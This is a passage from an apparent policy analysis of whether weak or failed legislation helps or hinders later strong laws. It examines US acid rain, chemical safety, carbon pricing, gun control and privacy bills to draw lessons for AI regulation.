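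Reassurance seems able to reduce support for regulating AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation. A weak law might also reassure people, but because they would believe someone was dealing with the problem, rather than because they would believe the problem was smaller.

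Weak measures might also reduce support for strong ones by raising trust in companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a 2023 national survey, found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support slowing AI development or banning advanced AI. Lundgren and Tallberg, however, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI needs regulation. The questions differ, since someone can trust AI companies and want them regulated but oppose a ban. Neither result shows that a voluntary commitment would raise trust, or that higher trust would reduce support for strong measures.

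A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could ask one group whether to adopt a law with outside audits and legal liability for frontier developers. A second group could answer the same question after deciding on a weaker law that only made developers publish their safety plans. A third group could do the same as the second, but first learn what the weaker law leaves out. If the carbon tax results carry over, support for the strong law would be lower in the second group than in the other two.

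### From survey respondents to governors

Even if a weak AI law reduced public support for a strong one, the loss might not matter much. The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. A loss of 15 points, as in the first carbon tax experiment, would still leave a large majority. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland found that majorities of both parties favoured five AI proposals before Congress in 2025, even though people were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation. AI bills have often failed despite this kind of support, so public opposition probably isn't what stops them. Crowding out would do more damage if it made supporters care less, because legislators can more safely ignore a majority that doesn't care much.

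The people who decide on bills may also react to weak measures. Malhotra and colleagues found the effect among officials and activists. More than half of the policy-school graduates in the carbon tax experiments had held jobs that involved public policy, and the effect was significant in that group too. The graduates even rated the nudge as slightly more effective than the tax, so training in public policy evidently doesn't stop people from overrating an easy solution.

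Still, these officials and graduates were answering hypothetical questions on their own. A legislator considering a strong bill will hear from groups that want it about what the existing law fails to do. In the carbon tax experiments, one piece of information like that was enough to remove the effect. In this respect, the surveys probably overstate how much a weak law would change legislators' minds.

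These experiments may understate the effect of limited time. A respondent can adopt two policies with two clicks, but a legislature that has just spent a session on AI may not want to spend another on it. If legislators move on to housing or health, the stronger bill can stall even though every member supports it as much as before, and an opinion survey would not detect this.

Lobbyists are the hardest group to study with experiments. An AI company that accepted SB 53, as some did, presumably compared it with the other laws it might have faced and gave little weight to its managers' feelings about moderation. Once the company has paid to comply, it may fight any stricter rule or, as insurers did with the airbag, ask the government to extend the rule to its competitors. Its choice will depend on costs and on its competitors, and the best evidence on that comes from industries that have been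 under a weak law for years.

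## Acid rain, toxic chemical and carbon bills

Congress failed to pass acid rain bills for most of the 1980s and regulated chemical makers under one weak law for forty years, but it eventually passed major laws on both subjects. Carbon pricing, which charges polluters for greenhouse gases through a tax or tradable permits, has failed in Congress since 2003, but Washington State adopted it after its voters had rejected it twice.

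### Acid rain

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides react in the air. In the 1980s most of the sulphur dioxide came from coal-fired power plants, many of them in the Midwest, and much of the damage was to lakes and forests in New England and Canada. So the states that would pay for a clean-up were not the ones that would benefit most.

George Mitchell, a Democratic senator from Maine, introduced a bill to control acid rain in 1981. Bosse (2018), in *George J. Mitchell*, recounts that the Senate's environment committee approved acid rain bills in 1982, 1984 and 1987, but none got a vote in the full Senate. Joskow and Schmalensee, in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, name three people who stood in the way. President Reagan opposed environmental regulation in general. John Dingell, who chaired the House committee in charge, feared any clean air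 bill would tighten limits on car exhaust. Robert Byrd, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, represented West Virginia, which mined high-sulphur coal.

By the end, a lack of support in the Senate was not the main obstacle. In 1988, 49 senators, including the Republican leader, signed a letter asking for a vote on Mitchell's latest bill, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Acid Rain* (1988). Byrd, who controlled the schedule, never called one. Mitchell and a group of 28 senators then offered to accept a smaller cut in sulphur, but the talks collapsed that autumn. Mitchell complained that some supporters of clean air refused to compromise because they hoped for better conditions later.

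Conditions improved within two months. George H. W. Bush, who had promised to be an environmental president, won the election in November 1988, and Mitchell replaced Byrd as majority leader. Bush proposed a bill in June 1989. The Senate committee approved a stricter one by 15 votes to 1, and Bush threatened to veto it over its cost. Mitchell took the bill off the floor, negotiated with the White House and other senators for a month, and returned with a weaker version. Byrd tried to add generous aid for miners who lost their jobs, which would have brought a veto, but the Senate rejected his proposal by 50 votes to 49. The Senate passed the bill in April 1990 by 89 to 11, and the House passed its own by 401 to 21. Negotiators from the two chambers were then able to strengthen several parts because Mitchell's deal with the White House covered only the Senate vote. The final version passed the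 Senate by 89 to 10 and the House by 401 to 25.

| | Yearly cut in sulphur dioxide | Full cut due | Yearly cut in nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell's bill, 1981 | 10 million tons, in 31 states | 1990 | – |
| Committee version, 1982 | 8 million tons | Varied with the method used | – |
| Committee bill, 1987 | 12 million tons | 2000 | 4 million tons |
| Bush's proposal, 1989 | 10 million tons | 2001 | 2 million tons |
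| The law, 1990 | 10 million tons | 2000 | 2 million tons |

The law required the same cut in sulphur as the first bill, ten years later, so by that comparison the proposal seems to have been delayed but not weakened. The last bill to fail is a fairer baseline, and compared with it, the law's sulphur cut was a sixth smaller and its nitrogen cut was half as large. The comparison with 1981 also slightly overstates the law's strength, because the cut had become easier to make. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) explain in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana much cheaper to ship east, and that emissions were already falling before the programme began.

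The law was strong in another respect. It put a permanent cap of about 9 million tons a year on power plants' emissions and let companies trade permits. Many of the earlier bills relied on limits per unit of fuel, which allow total emissions to rise when plants burn more coal. Almost every company complied with the law, and emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004 even though coal-fired generation grew by 25%.

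The delay meant forgoing large benefits. Schmalensee and Stavins put the programme's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Nearly all the benefit comes from people inhaling fewer fine particles, which hardly anyone foresaw in 1990. A sponsor who waits ten years to get an annual cut of 12 million tons instead of 10 million needs another fifty years to make up the lost reductions. Waiting from 1988 to 1990 was much more worthwhile. If the 1988 compromise had passed, its lower target would have become the status quo, and Congress might not have reopened the subject two years later.

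The new president and the new majority leader seem to explain most of the timing. Employment in eastern coal mines had also fallen from about 202,000 to 115,000 over the decade, and the share of Americans who wanted environmental improvements "regardless of cost" had risen from 45% to 80%. Dingell, who had the power to block a bill, changed course without being replaced. He still chaired his committee when it approved the 1990 bill by 42 to 1.

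The failed bills did leave something behind. The EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* describes Bush's plan as building on the proposals Congress had put forward in the 1980s, and its sulphur target was the one in Mitchell's first bill. The trading system came from elsewhere, mainly from a plan that the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, circulated in 1988. (Schmalensee worked on Bush's proposal, so these accounts are partly an insider's.)

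The law didn't let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lower the cap when evidence of the health benefits came in. In 2002 President George W. Bush proposed a bill to tighten it, which died in committee in March 2005. Two months later his EPA issued a rule with the same aim, which it could do without Congress by using powers elsewhere in the Clean Air Act. A court struck the rule down in 2008, then let it stand while the agency wrote a replacement. By 2010 power plants emitted 5.1 million tons, far below the cap.

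### Toxic chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was supposed to let the EPA regulate industrial chemicals, but it allowed tens of thousands of them onto the market without any safety review. Congress did not overhaul it until 2016. Forty years is about as long as lock-in lasts, although a weak law can also survive for decades because few people care about the subject.

Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the first of many bills to replace it in 2005. A Senate committee approved a version of the best known, the Safe Chemicals Act, on a party-line vote in 2012, but it went no further. Lautenberg reintroduced the bill on April 10, 2013, with 28 other senators, none of them Republicans. Six weeks later he and David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, sponsored a much milder bill.

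Lautenberg died that June. Tom Udall, another Democrat, took over the negotiations with Vitter, and a committee approved their revised bill by 15 to 5 in April 2015. The House passed the final version by 403 to 12 in May 2016, and the Senate agreed in June without a recorded vote. President Obama signed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act on June 22.

The table shows how some of the main duties changed. Its left-hand column uses the 2011 version of the Safe Chemicals Act, which the Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Reform of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* compares with the old law.

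| Safe Chemicals Act | The law of 2016 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers must show that their chemicals are safe | The EPA must judge whether a chemical poses an "unreasonable risk", without weighing the cost of regulating it | Weakened |
| Manufacturers must supply a minimum set of safety data | The EPA can order tests when it needs them | Weakened |
| The EPA must find places with unusually high exposure and plan to reduce it | No such duty | Dropped |
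| States may set stricter rules | EPA decisions override many new state rules | Weakened |

The bill was therefore heavily diluted, but the law was still far stronger than the status quo. *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* (2026), from Toxic-Free Future, a campaign group that wanted a stronger law, says it set the first enforceable deadlines for the EPA's work on chemicals and charged industry fees to pay for that work.

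Federal preemption of state rules, the last row of the table, was the concession needed to pass the law. Under the 1976 act, the EPA could override state rules on a chemical only by regulating that chemical itself, which it seldom did. More than 30 states filled the gap by restricting individual chemicals such as lead, mercury and flame retardants. *The Most Contentious Issue* (2016), by the law firm K&L Gates, says that the rising cost of complying with these different rules led the industry to want a federal law with strong preemption. Disagreement over preemption had also blocked earlier attempts at reform.

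Under the compromise, once the EPA has restricted a chemical, or found that it poses no unreasonable risk, states generally can't add new restrictions covering the same risks and uses. They also have to wait while the EPA studies a chemical it has marked as high priority. EWG, an environmental group, objected that this pause could last three years or longer.

Important exceptions preserve state restrictions from before April 22, 2016, and measures under older state laws such as California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about harmful chemicals. States can also apply for waivers. Senator Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, told the Senate just before the final vote that the pause would not apply to the first ten chemicals the EPA evaluated or to chemicals that companies had asked it to study (Congressional Record, 2016).

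States did better out of this than they would have under Lautenberg and Vitter's first deal, the 2013 bill. Environmental Defense Fund's *Comparing the Udall-Vitter chemical safety reform bill to the past bill* (2015) judged the 2015 version more restrictive of states than the 1976 act but "much less preemptive" than the 2013 bill. It also found 13 areas in which the newer bill was better overall. The group supported a compromise, so it had reason to be generous, but the terms clearly moved in the states' favor. Sponsors gave up a lot in the 2013 deal and won some of it back over the next three years.

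State laws changed the industry's view of the status quo. No election had removed an opponent, and Republicans took control of the Senate in 2015, which should have made passage harder. Lautenberg may have learned from his failed bills which demands Republicans would never accept, as the bargaining models would suggest, but it is hard to attribute the Republicans' willingness to deal to those bills.

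The old law let states pass their own laws, which created the pressure for a stronger federal one. The new law limits that freedom, so the next reform may take longer if the EPA becomes lax. Toxic-Free Future thinks states can still lead on "many, if not most" chemicals, though.

### Federal carbon pricing

Senators John McCain, a Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Democrat, proposed a cap on greenhouse gases that would have returned emissions from most of the economy to their 2000 level by 2010. The Senate rejected it by 55 to 43 in October 2003. They tried again in 2005 and got five fewer votes, losing by 60 to 38.

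The next major bill, named Waxman-Markey after two House Democrats, was stronger. It would have cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. Democrats had won Congress and the presidency in the meantime, so they had less reason to offer the milder bill that bargaining models predict after a defeat. The House passed the bill 219 to 212 in June 2009, but the Senate gave up on its own version in July 2010 without a floor vote.

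Support had also split along party lines. Schmalensee and Stavins point out that 87% of Republican senators voted for the acid rain law in 1990, whereas only 4% of House Republicans voted for Waxman-Markey. Both relied on a cap with tradable permits, which a Republican administration had proposed for acid rain, but opponents of Waxman-Markey called it "cap-and-tax". Congress had become friendlier to acid rain legislation while campaigners waited, but Republicans in Congress became much more hostile to climate legislation after 2003.

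Twelve years passed before Congress adopted a major climate law. The Senate approved the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 by 51 to 50, with no Republican votes and the vice president breaking the tie.

| Waxman-Markey | Inflation Reduction Act |
|---|---|
| A falling cap on most of the economy's emissions | No cap |
| Companies must hold a permit for each ton they emit | No permits; a fee on excess methane from large oil and gas facilities |
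| Electricity suppliers must meet 20% of demand from renewables and savings by 2020 | No such duty; tax credits for clean power |
| Public money for clean technology | Far more public money for clean technology |

The 2022 law dealt with the same problem as Waxman-Markey but kept almost none of its requirements. It mostly paid companies and households to pollute less, largely by extending and enlarging tax credits that predated the bill. By the definition used here, it is a different policy, so it does not count as later passage of Waxman-Markey.

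The long gap is not clear evidence that defeat does harm. Driscoll (2025), in *Laying Green Groundwork*, writes that policymakers largely abandoned carbon pricing after 2009, and Schmalensee and Stavins think the campaign against Waxman-Markey tarnished the whole method. But Republicans controlled the House from 2011 until 2019 and would have blocked a carbon price even if nobody had proposed one before. Driscoll's own explanation is that senators from both parties feared higher energy prices, because American growth depends unusually heavily on consumer spending, which uses a lot of fossil fuel. That obstacle existed both before and after the bill failed.

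President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act undid much of the 2022 law. The Senate passed it in July 2025, again by 51 to 50. The act ended the tax credits for buying electric cars that September and those for home solar panels at the end of the year. Wind and solar farms could still claim credits only if builders started work by July 4, 2026 or finished by the end of 2027. The act also postponed the methane fee to 2034. Some support for manufacturers survived, and Driscoll notes that subsidies for making certain solar components grew.

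### Washington State

Washington state voters rejected a carbon tax in November 2016 by about 59% to 41%. The tax would have started at $15 a ton, with the money returned through cuts in other taxes. Some environmental and labour groups opposed it because they wanted to spend the money on clean energy and poorer communities. A 2018 measure proposed a carbon fee, also starting at $15 a ton, and would have spent the money as those groups wanted. Oil companies spent about $30 million against it, and it lost by 57% to 43%.

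In 2021 the state legislature passed the Climate Commitment Act, which set a falling cap on emissions and made large polluters buy permits, though it gave some industries and utilities theirs for free. The oil company BP, which had helped pay for the campaign against the 2018 measure, supported the bill.

The act is clearly a successor to the 2018 measure. Both reserved at least 35% of their spending for the communities that suffer most from pollution and at least 10% for projects backed by Native American tribes. Permits sold for $48.50 a ton at the act's first auction in 2023, more than twice what the 2018 fee would have reached by then. The free permits weaken this comparison somewhat, but the act still costs most polluters more per ton, so it is hardly a diluted version of the 2018 measure.

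The move from the ballot to the legislature probably mattered most. Legislators could give particular industries free permits, while voters could only accept or reject a fixed text. Democrats had also enlarged their majority in the state senate in 2018. The failed measure seems to have helped shape the later bill, because its supporters had already worked out how to divide the money.

Opponents then put repeal on the ballot, and in November 2024 voters rejected it by about 62% to 38%. The law may have won people over in three years, since by then it was paying for buses, ferries and much else. But some voters may simply have preferred the status quo, since a majority voted "no" all three times, and each time "no" meant leaving the rules alone. If 43% of voters always favour carbon pricing, 38% always oppose it, and 19% vote for whatever is already in place, carbon pricing loses with 43% when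 it is new and survives with 62% once it is law, without anyone changing their mind. Different turnout and different campaigns could also explain some of the gap. On any of these explanations, carbon pricing was much easier to keep once it was law than to pass by ballot.

### Whether weak policies prepare the way for strong ones

Some political scientists think governments do better to start with popular measures and add unpopular ones later. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, argue that California and the European Union succeeded this way. Both began by supporting clean technology, which created companies and workers who gained from climate policy and would lobby for more. This support also made clean technology cheaper, which reduced the cost of a later carbon price. Michael Pahle and colleagues made a similar argument in 2018, using California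 and Germany as examples. They advised governments to choose early policies that remove obstacles to stricter ones, such as cost, industry opposition or a lack of capable institutions.

This theory of ratcheting is in tension with the experiments in which a green nudge reduced support for a carbon tax. Both could be right, because the nudge changed individuals' opinions, while sequencing works mainly through organised interests.

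The best evidence is that most countries with a carbon price had first adopted policies to support green industry, as Driscoll reports from an earlier study by Meckling and others. The theory predicts this pattern, but we would also see it if the order made no difference. Handing out money is easier than charging for pollution, so most governments will do it first, and countries whose voters care about the climate will tend to do both. A better test would compare how often countries that adopted subsidies went on to adopt a carbon price with how often similar countries without subsidies adopted one.

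Meckling and colleagues themselves warn of lock-in, and of companies capturing more public money than they need. A solar manufacturer that depends on subsidies will lobby for subsidies, and may not care much about a carbon price. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, a later paper by Luo, Peng and colleagues, including Meckling, used a model of the American economy and found that starting with subsidies still left a need for penalties of similar size later on. Subsidies might make those penalties easier to pass, but the model wasn't built to test that.

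In March 2025, 21 House Republicans, many with new factories or energy projects in their districts, asked their leaders to protect the Inflation Reduction Act's energy credits. Four months later, nearly all of them voted for the bill that cut those credits. Driscoll thinks the act would have built a constituency for carbon pricing with more time, and three years is short compared with the decades that California and Europe took. But supporters can do little to protect a law if the other party can repeal it before they become powerful.

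The theory also implies that a weak law is more worth having if it creates groups that gain from defending or extending it. Washington's permits raise money, and the people who receive it have a reason to defend the cap. A law that only makes companies publish safety plans gives few people such a reason. Requiring outside audits would at least give work to auditors, who would gain if legislators later extended the requirement to more companies.

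## Background check and assault weapon bills

Congress passed a background check law for gun buyers in 1993, after six years of failed bills, but has never extended it to most private sales. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons", but it let the ban lapse in 2004, and every attempt to restore it has failed. Sponsors kept reintroducing much the same proposals, which makes it easier to see what had changed when one passed.

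### The Brady bill

In February 1987, Representative Edward Feighan and Senator Howard Metzenbaum introduced a bill to make handgun buyers wait seven days, to give police time to check the buyers' records. It was later named after James Brady, President Reagan's press secretary, whom a gunman had permanently disabled while trying to kill Reagan in 1981.

*Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (Bea and Sayler, 1997) reports that a House committee removed private sales from the bill in 1988, leaving only sales by licensed dealers. The House still defeated the bill that September, voting 228 to 182 to replace the waiting period with an order to the Justice Department to plan a system for identifying felons who try to buy guns. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun-rights lobby, had endorsed the substitute, while Reagan supported the waiting period, according to the Los Angeles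 Times' *House Backs NRA, Rejects 7-Day Wait for Handguns* (1988).

Feighan reintroduced the bill in 1989 with 152 cosponsors, but the full House never voted on it. In May 1991 the House passed a new version by 239 to 186. The Los Angeles Times' *Brady Bill OKd by House; Gun Lobby Set Back* reports that members first rejected an instant computer check, which the NRA and President George H. W. Bush preferred. Gun control groups called that plan a sham because the system could take years to build.

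The Senate then combined the two plans, requiring a waiting period at first and an instant check later. But it put the combined plan in a large crime bill that Bush and many Republican senators opposed for other reasons, such as its rules on prisoners' appeals. Supporters failed to end a filibuster in November 1991 and again in March 1992, and a last effort failed that October.

Bill Clinton, who had promised to sign the Brady bill, became president in January 1993. In November the House passed it as a separate bill by 238 to 189. A Senate vote to end debate failed by 57 to 42, but the opponents relented and the Senate passed the bill the next day by 63 to 36.

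| | Bill of 1987 | Version defeated in 1988 | Law until November 1998 | Law since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a handgun | Seven days | Seven days | Five business days | None if the instant check clears the buyer; three business days if it gives no answer |
| Guns covered | Handguns | Handguns | Handguns | All firearms |
| Private sales | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

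The wait in the 1993 law was almost as long as the one in the failed bills, because five business days usually take a week. The main concession was that the wait would end after five years. Supporters lost the "cooling-off" time they thought would prevent some suicides and crimes of passion, but they gained checks on rifles and shotguns. The instant check, which opponents had first proposed as a way to stop the bill, became the permanent part of the law. Sponsors had already given up on covering private sales before the 1988 defeat, so the defeat can't explain that loss.

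Clinton's replacement of Bush mattered mainly in the final stage. House support for the waiting period had already risen from 182 votes in 1988 to 239 in 1991, even though Bush, who opposed the wait, had succeeded Reagan, who supported it. In 1993, with Clinton in office, the bill got 238 votes. Repeated attempts may have made House members more willing to support the bill, although rising violent crime would have had the same effect on a new bill. Because Clinton promised to sign the bill, sponsors no longer had to attach it to a crime package that Bush might accept. They still had to overcome a filibuster, which they did with a text close to the 1991 compromise.

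Unlike the chemicals law of 2016, the Brady Act let states pass stricter laws. The House rejected an NRA-backed amendment that would have let the instant check override state waiting periods. Representative Charles Schumer, the amendment's main opponent, said it would wipe out laws in 23 states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HOUSE OF REPRESENTATIVES : Brady Bill on Gun Control*.

In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not order local police to run the checks, but many kept running them voluntarily until the national system opened. The Justice Department estimated that checks had stopped about 6,600 purchases a month in the law's first 28 months. It did not know how many of the blocked buyers got a gun some other way.

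### Manchin-Toomey and the act of 2022

*Bipartisan Safer Communities Act (P.L. 117-159)* (Duff, 2022) cites an estimate that about one in five gun transfers is private. Federal law requires no background check on most of these transfers. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. Senate Democrats responded with a bill that required checks on nearly all private sales.

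Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, offered a milder version that covered only sales at gun shows and sales that the buyer or seller had advertised (Congressional Research Service, *Gun Control Legislation in the 113th Congress*). It exempted family and friends, according to PolitiFact.

On April 17, 2013, the Senate voted on this and several other amendments, having agreed that each would need 60 votes. The table compares five of the amendments with the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, which passed nine years later. The amendment results are from the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2013).

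| Amendment in 2013 | Votes | In the act of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| New crimes of gun trafficking and of buying a gun for someone who may not have one | 58–42 | Kept |
| States must honour one another's permits to carry concealed guns | 57–43 | Dropped |
| Manchin-Toomey background checks | 54–46 | Weakened: more people who resell guns for profit must get a licence and run checks |
| Ban on magazines of more than ten rounds | 46–54 | Dropped |
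| Assault weapons ban | 40–60 | Dropped |

Manchin-Toomey had 55 supporters. Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013) explains that Harry Reid, the majority leader, switched his vote to no so that he could call another vote later. Only four Republicans voted yes, so narrowing the bill had won over very few opponents. When Manchin tried again in December 2015, after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, he got 48 votes. Democrats had lost nine Senate seats by then. The House passed a bill for near-universal background checks in 2021, but the Senate did not act on it.

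In May 2022 gunmen killed ten people at a grocery store in Buffalo, New York, and then 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The Senate passed the new act a month later by 65 to 33, with 15 Republicans in favour, and the House agreed by 234 to 193. Fram (2022) called the act a "measured compromise" in *Congress has just passed the most significant gun violence bill in decades*.

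The act is a successor to the 2013 package, and its section on trafficking has the same title as the 2013 amendment. It leaves out the checks on private sales that were the purpose of Manchin-Toomey, but adds some duties that the 2013 amendments lacked. For buyers under 21, the authorities must look for juvenile and mental health records and may take up to ten business days. People convicted of violence against someone they were dating lose the right to own a gun, usually for five years. The act also gives states $750 million for court programmes that deal with people in crisis, including orders to take away a dangerous person's guns.

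Uvalde probably explains why the act passed when it did. The same Congress had done nothing with the House's bill for more than a year, and there had been no election in between. CBS News' *Senate passes most significant gun control legislation in decades* reports that John Cornyn, the Texan who led the talks for the Republicans, told the Senate that the bill "responds" to the two shootings. The extra checks on young buyers also suggest a link to Uvalde, where the gunman was 18 and had bought his guns legally.

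But a shooting alone was not enough, since Newtown was at least as shocking and no such law followed. Democrats asked for much less in 2022. According to the San Antonio Observer's *Senate Approves Bipartisan Gun Safety Bill*, they gave up a minimum age of 21 for buying semi-automatic rifles, a ban on selling large magazines, and a federal law for taking guns from dangerous people. They also agreed to let the special checks on young buyers expire after ten years. The Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, said he hoped the bill would please suburban voters his party had lost. Texas Tribune's *U.S. Senate approves first major gun legislation since 1994* (2022) calls the changes modest.

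Of the four gun control amendments in the table, the one that came closest to passing in 2013 returned intact, the next closest returned in a much weaker form, and the other two did not return. Four amendments can't prove much, but they suggest that separate votes on the parts of a failed bill, unlike a single vote on the whole package, can show a later sponsor which parts to keep.

The act's effect on private sales depends on who counts as a dealer. Sellers used to need a licence if they dealt in guns mainly for "livelihood and profit", but the act dropped "livelihood". The Congressional Research Service's *Firearms Dealers "Engaged in the Business"* (2026) describes what followed. In 2024 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that interpreted the new wording broadly. The Justice Department expected about 23,000 more sellers to need licences. In May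 2026, under President Trump, the bureau proposed to delete most of the rule, saying it had not increased licences or background checks. In June a federal court in Texas blocked the government from enforcing the rule. That October the ATF was appealing a decision on the rule, according to Knighton (2026), in *Cekada Explains ATF's Appeal of 'Engaged in the Business' Rule Decision*. The wording that Congress passed is still law, but the rule may not long outlast the administration that issued it.

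### The assault weapons ban

An assault weapons ban also failed in the House before one passed. In October 1991 the House removed a ban from its crime bill by 247 votes to 177, a day after a gunman killed 23 people in a cafeteria in Killeen, Texas. The Los Angeles Times' *Ban on Assault Rifles, Big Ammo Clips Dies in House* quotes Sarah Brady, James Brady's wife and the head of the campaign group Handgun Control, as saying that members were "going to regret this vote". In May 1994 the House passed a ban by 216 to 214, with Clinton lobbying for it.

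The ban took effect that September as part of another crime bill. It stopped companies from making magazines of more than ten rounds and many semi-automatic guns with military features, such as a bayonet mount or a folding stock. People could keep and resell existing guns and magazines. The ban's sponsors also accepted an expiry date ten years away.

Supporters came fairly close to renewing the assault weapons ban. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend it, as an amendment to a bill that would have protected gun makers from lawsuits. The NRA wanted the lawsuit bill, but not with the ban attached, and the Senate rejected the combined bill 90 to 8. The House never voted on an extension, so the ban lapsed in September.

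Members of Congress have introduced new bans many times since then. The one that got 40 votes in the Senate in 2013 was stricter than the old law. In July 2022, a month after the compromise on guns became law, the House passed another by 217 to 213, but the Senate never voted on it. If repeated attempts wear down resistance, some sign of that should have appeared in the Senate after more than twenty years, but support there was lower in 2013 than in 2004. The parties had also moved further apart on guns, which could have hidden a small benefit from the repeated attempts.

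Passing the assault weapons ban may have made another one harder to pass. Democrats lost control of the House two months after Clinton signed it, and Clinton blamed the gun vote for some of the defeats. Many in the party then avoided the subject for years. Legislators who believed Clinton's explanation had a reason not to try again, whether or not he was right.

The expiry date did more damage, because it changed which side needed a majority. While the ban was in force, its opponents had to repeal it. The House voted to do so in 1996, by 239 to 173, but the Senate never took up the repeal. When the ban was due to expire in 2004, its opponents only had to prevent a vote on renewing it. In 2013, 40 senators voted to bring back the ban, 20 fewer than it needed. If the old ban had been permanent and Congress had voted to repeal it, 34 senators could have upheld a veto by President Obama.

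An expiry date can still be worth accepting if a bill would fail without one. This bill might have, since the vote was only 216 to 214. But the sponsor should expect to need a new majority later, possibly in a much less friendly Congress.

### Mass shootings and state gun laws

Newtown and Uvalde are too few cases to show how much mass shootings usually change gun laws. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, studied the question across all 50 states. They collected data on mass shootings and on 20,409 gun bills from 1990 to 2014, 3,199 of which became law. They counted a shooting if it was unrelated to gangs, drugs or other crime and killed at least four people, at least three of whom were not the gunman's relatives or partners.

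Luca and colleagues compared gun legislation before and after a mass shooting in the state where it happened with legislation over the same period in other states. Nobody can predict which state will have the next mass shooting, so the states that have one in a given year should otherwise be much like the rest. This comparison therefore tests whether a sudden event changes the law much better than a study of famous bills would.

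Luca and colleagues found that a mass shooting raised the number of gun bills that legislators introduced in the following year by about 15%, or 2.4 bills in an average state. The increase was larger when more people died and when television news covered guns more. The researchers also paid eight people to judge from summaries whether the new laws tightened or loosened gun restrictions, without knowing which state or party each law came from. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws that loosened restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting, while under Democrats it did not change significantly. The number of laws that tightened restrictions did not rise significantly overall.

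Most of the extra attention therefore led to bills that failed, and where it clearly changed the law, it helped the side that already controlled the legislature. Because a policy window can help either side, advocates who expect an AI disaster to revive a failed safety bill should also consider who will be in power when it happens and what other proposals those legislators may have ready.

The evidence on stricter laws is weaker than the evidence on looser ones. The estimates are imprecise, and the classifiers disagreed so often that this part of the analysis could include only 37% of the laws. Laws that tightened restrictions increased under both parties after shootings that killed ten or more people, but that result rests on 11 cases. The method also leaves out nationwide responses to a shooting, such as the 2022 act.

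Florida first tightened and then loosened its gun laws after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland in February 2018. Within a month, its Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 and created a procedure for taking guns from dangerous people. The next year it let teachers carry guns in class.

Luca and colleagues also checked whether a burst of gun legislation in one year led to more the next year. They found no substantial effect after accounting for each state's usual level of activity. This is mild evidence against the idea that failed bills build momentum, but it concerns the number of bills, so we can infer little from it about whether a particular bill eventually passes.

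### Washington's ballot measure

In 2013, a few months after Newtown, a bill to require background checks on private gun sales died in Washington State's House of Representatives because its sponsors could not find enough votes. Supporters then collected signatures for Initiative 594, which would do the same thing. The legislature could have adopted the initiative but took no action, so it went to voters, who approved it by 59% to 41% in November 2014. They also rejected, by 55% to 45%, a rival measure that would have barred the state from requiring stricter checks than federal law does.

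The initiative covered nearly all private sales, with exceptions such as gifts between close relatives, so it was broader than Manchin-Toomey. Its supporters had avoided dilution by going around the veto player instead of bargaining with it. (Sometimes campaigners need only threaten to do this, as they did over privacy in California.)

Stronger rules followed. In 2016 voters let courts order the removal of guns from dangerous people, and in 2018 they raised the minimum age for buying semi-automatic rifles to 21. The legislature banned the sale of large magazines in 2022 and of assault weapons in 2023. This looks like ratcheting, and the 2014 result may have shown legislators that gun control was safer to support than they had thought. But Democrats won full control of the legislature in late 2017, which could explain the 2022 and 2023 laws without ratcheting.

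The same state's voters twice rejected a price on carbon that the legislature later adopted, so a ballot measure is not always easier to pass than a bill. Ballot measures work when most voters want a law and the legislature blocks it. Even then, polls predict the result poorly. Surveys often found that about 90% of Americans favoured background checks on all gun sales, but in 2016 a measure to require them passed in Nevada with only 50.4% of the vote and lost in Maine with 48%.

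Only about half the states let citizens propose laws this way, and a measure that wins the vote can still go unenforced. Nevada's measure relied on the FBI to run the checks. The FBI declined, the state's attorney general declared the law unenforceable, and private sales went unchecked until the legislature passed a replacement in 2019.

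## Federal and state privacy bills

Privacy bills are the nearest precedent for AI bills. Many of the same companies and legislators are involved, and in both fields some members of Congress want one national law that would override state laws. Congress has never passed a comprehensive privacy law, one that covers personal data across the whole economy. By June 2026, 23 states had passed one, and nearly all used the framework of a bill that has repeatedly failed in Washington State.

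### Three federal bills

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have let companies collect only the personal data they needed to provide a product or service. People could have seen, corrected and deleted data about themselves and, in some circumstances, sued a company that broke the rules. In return, the bill would have overridden many state privacy laws. A House committee approved it 53 to 2, according to *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Fitzgerald works for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group.

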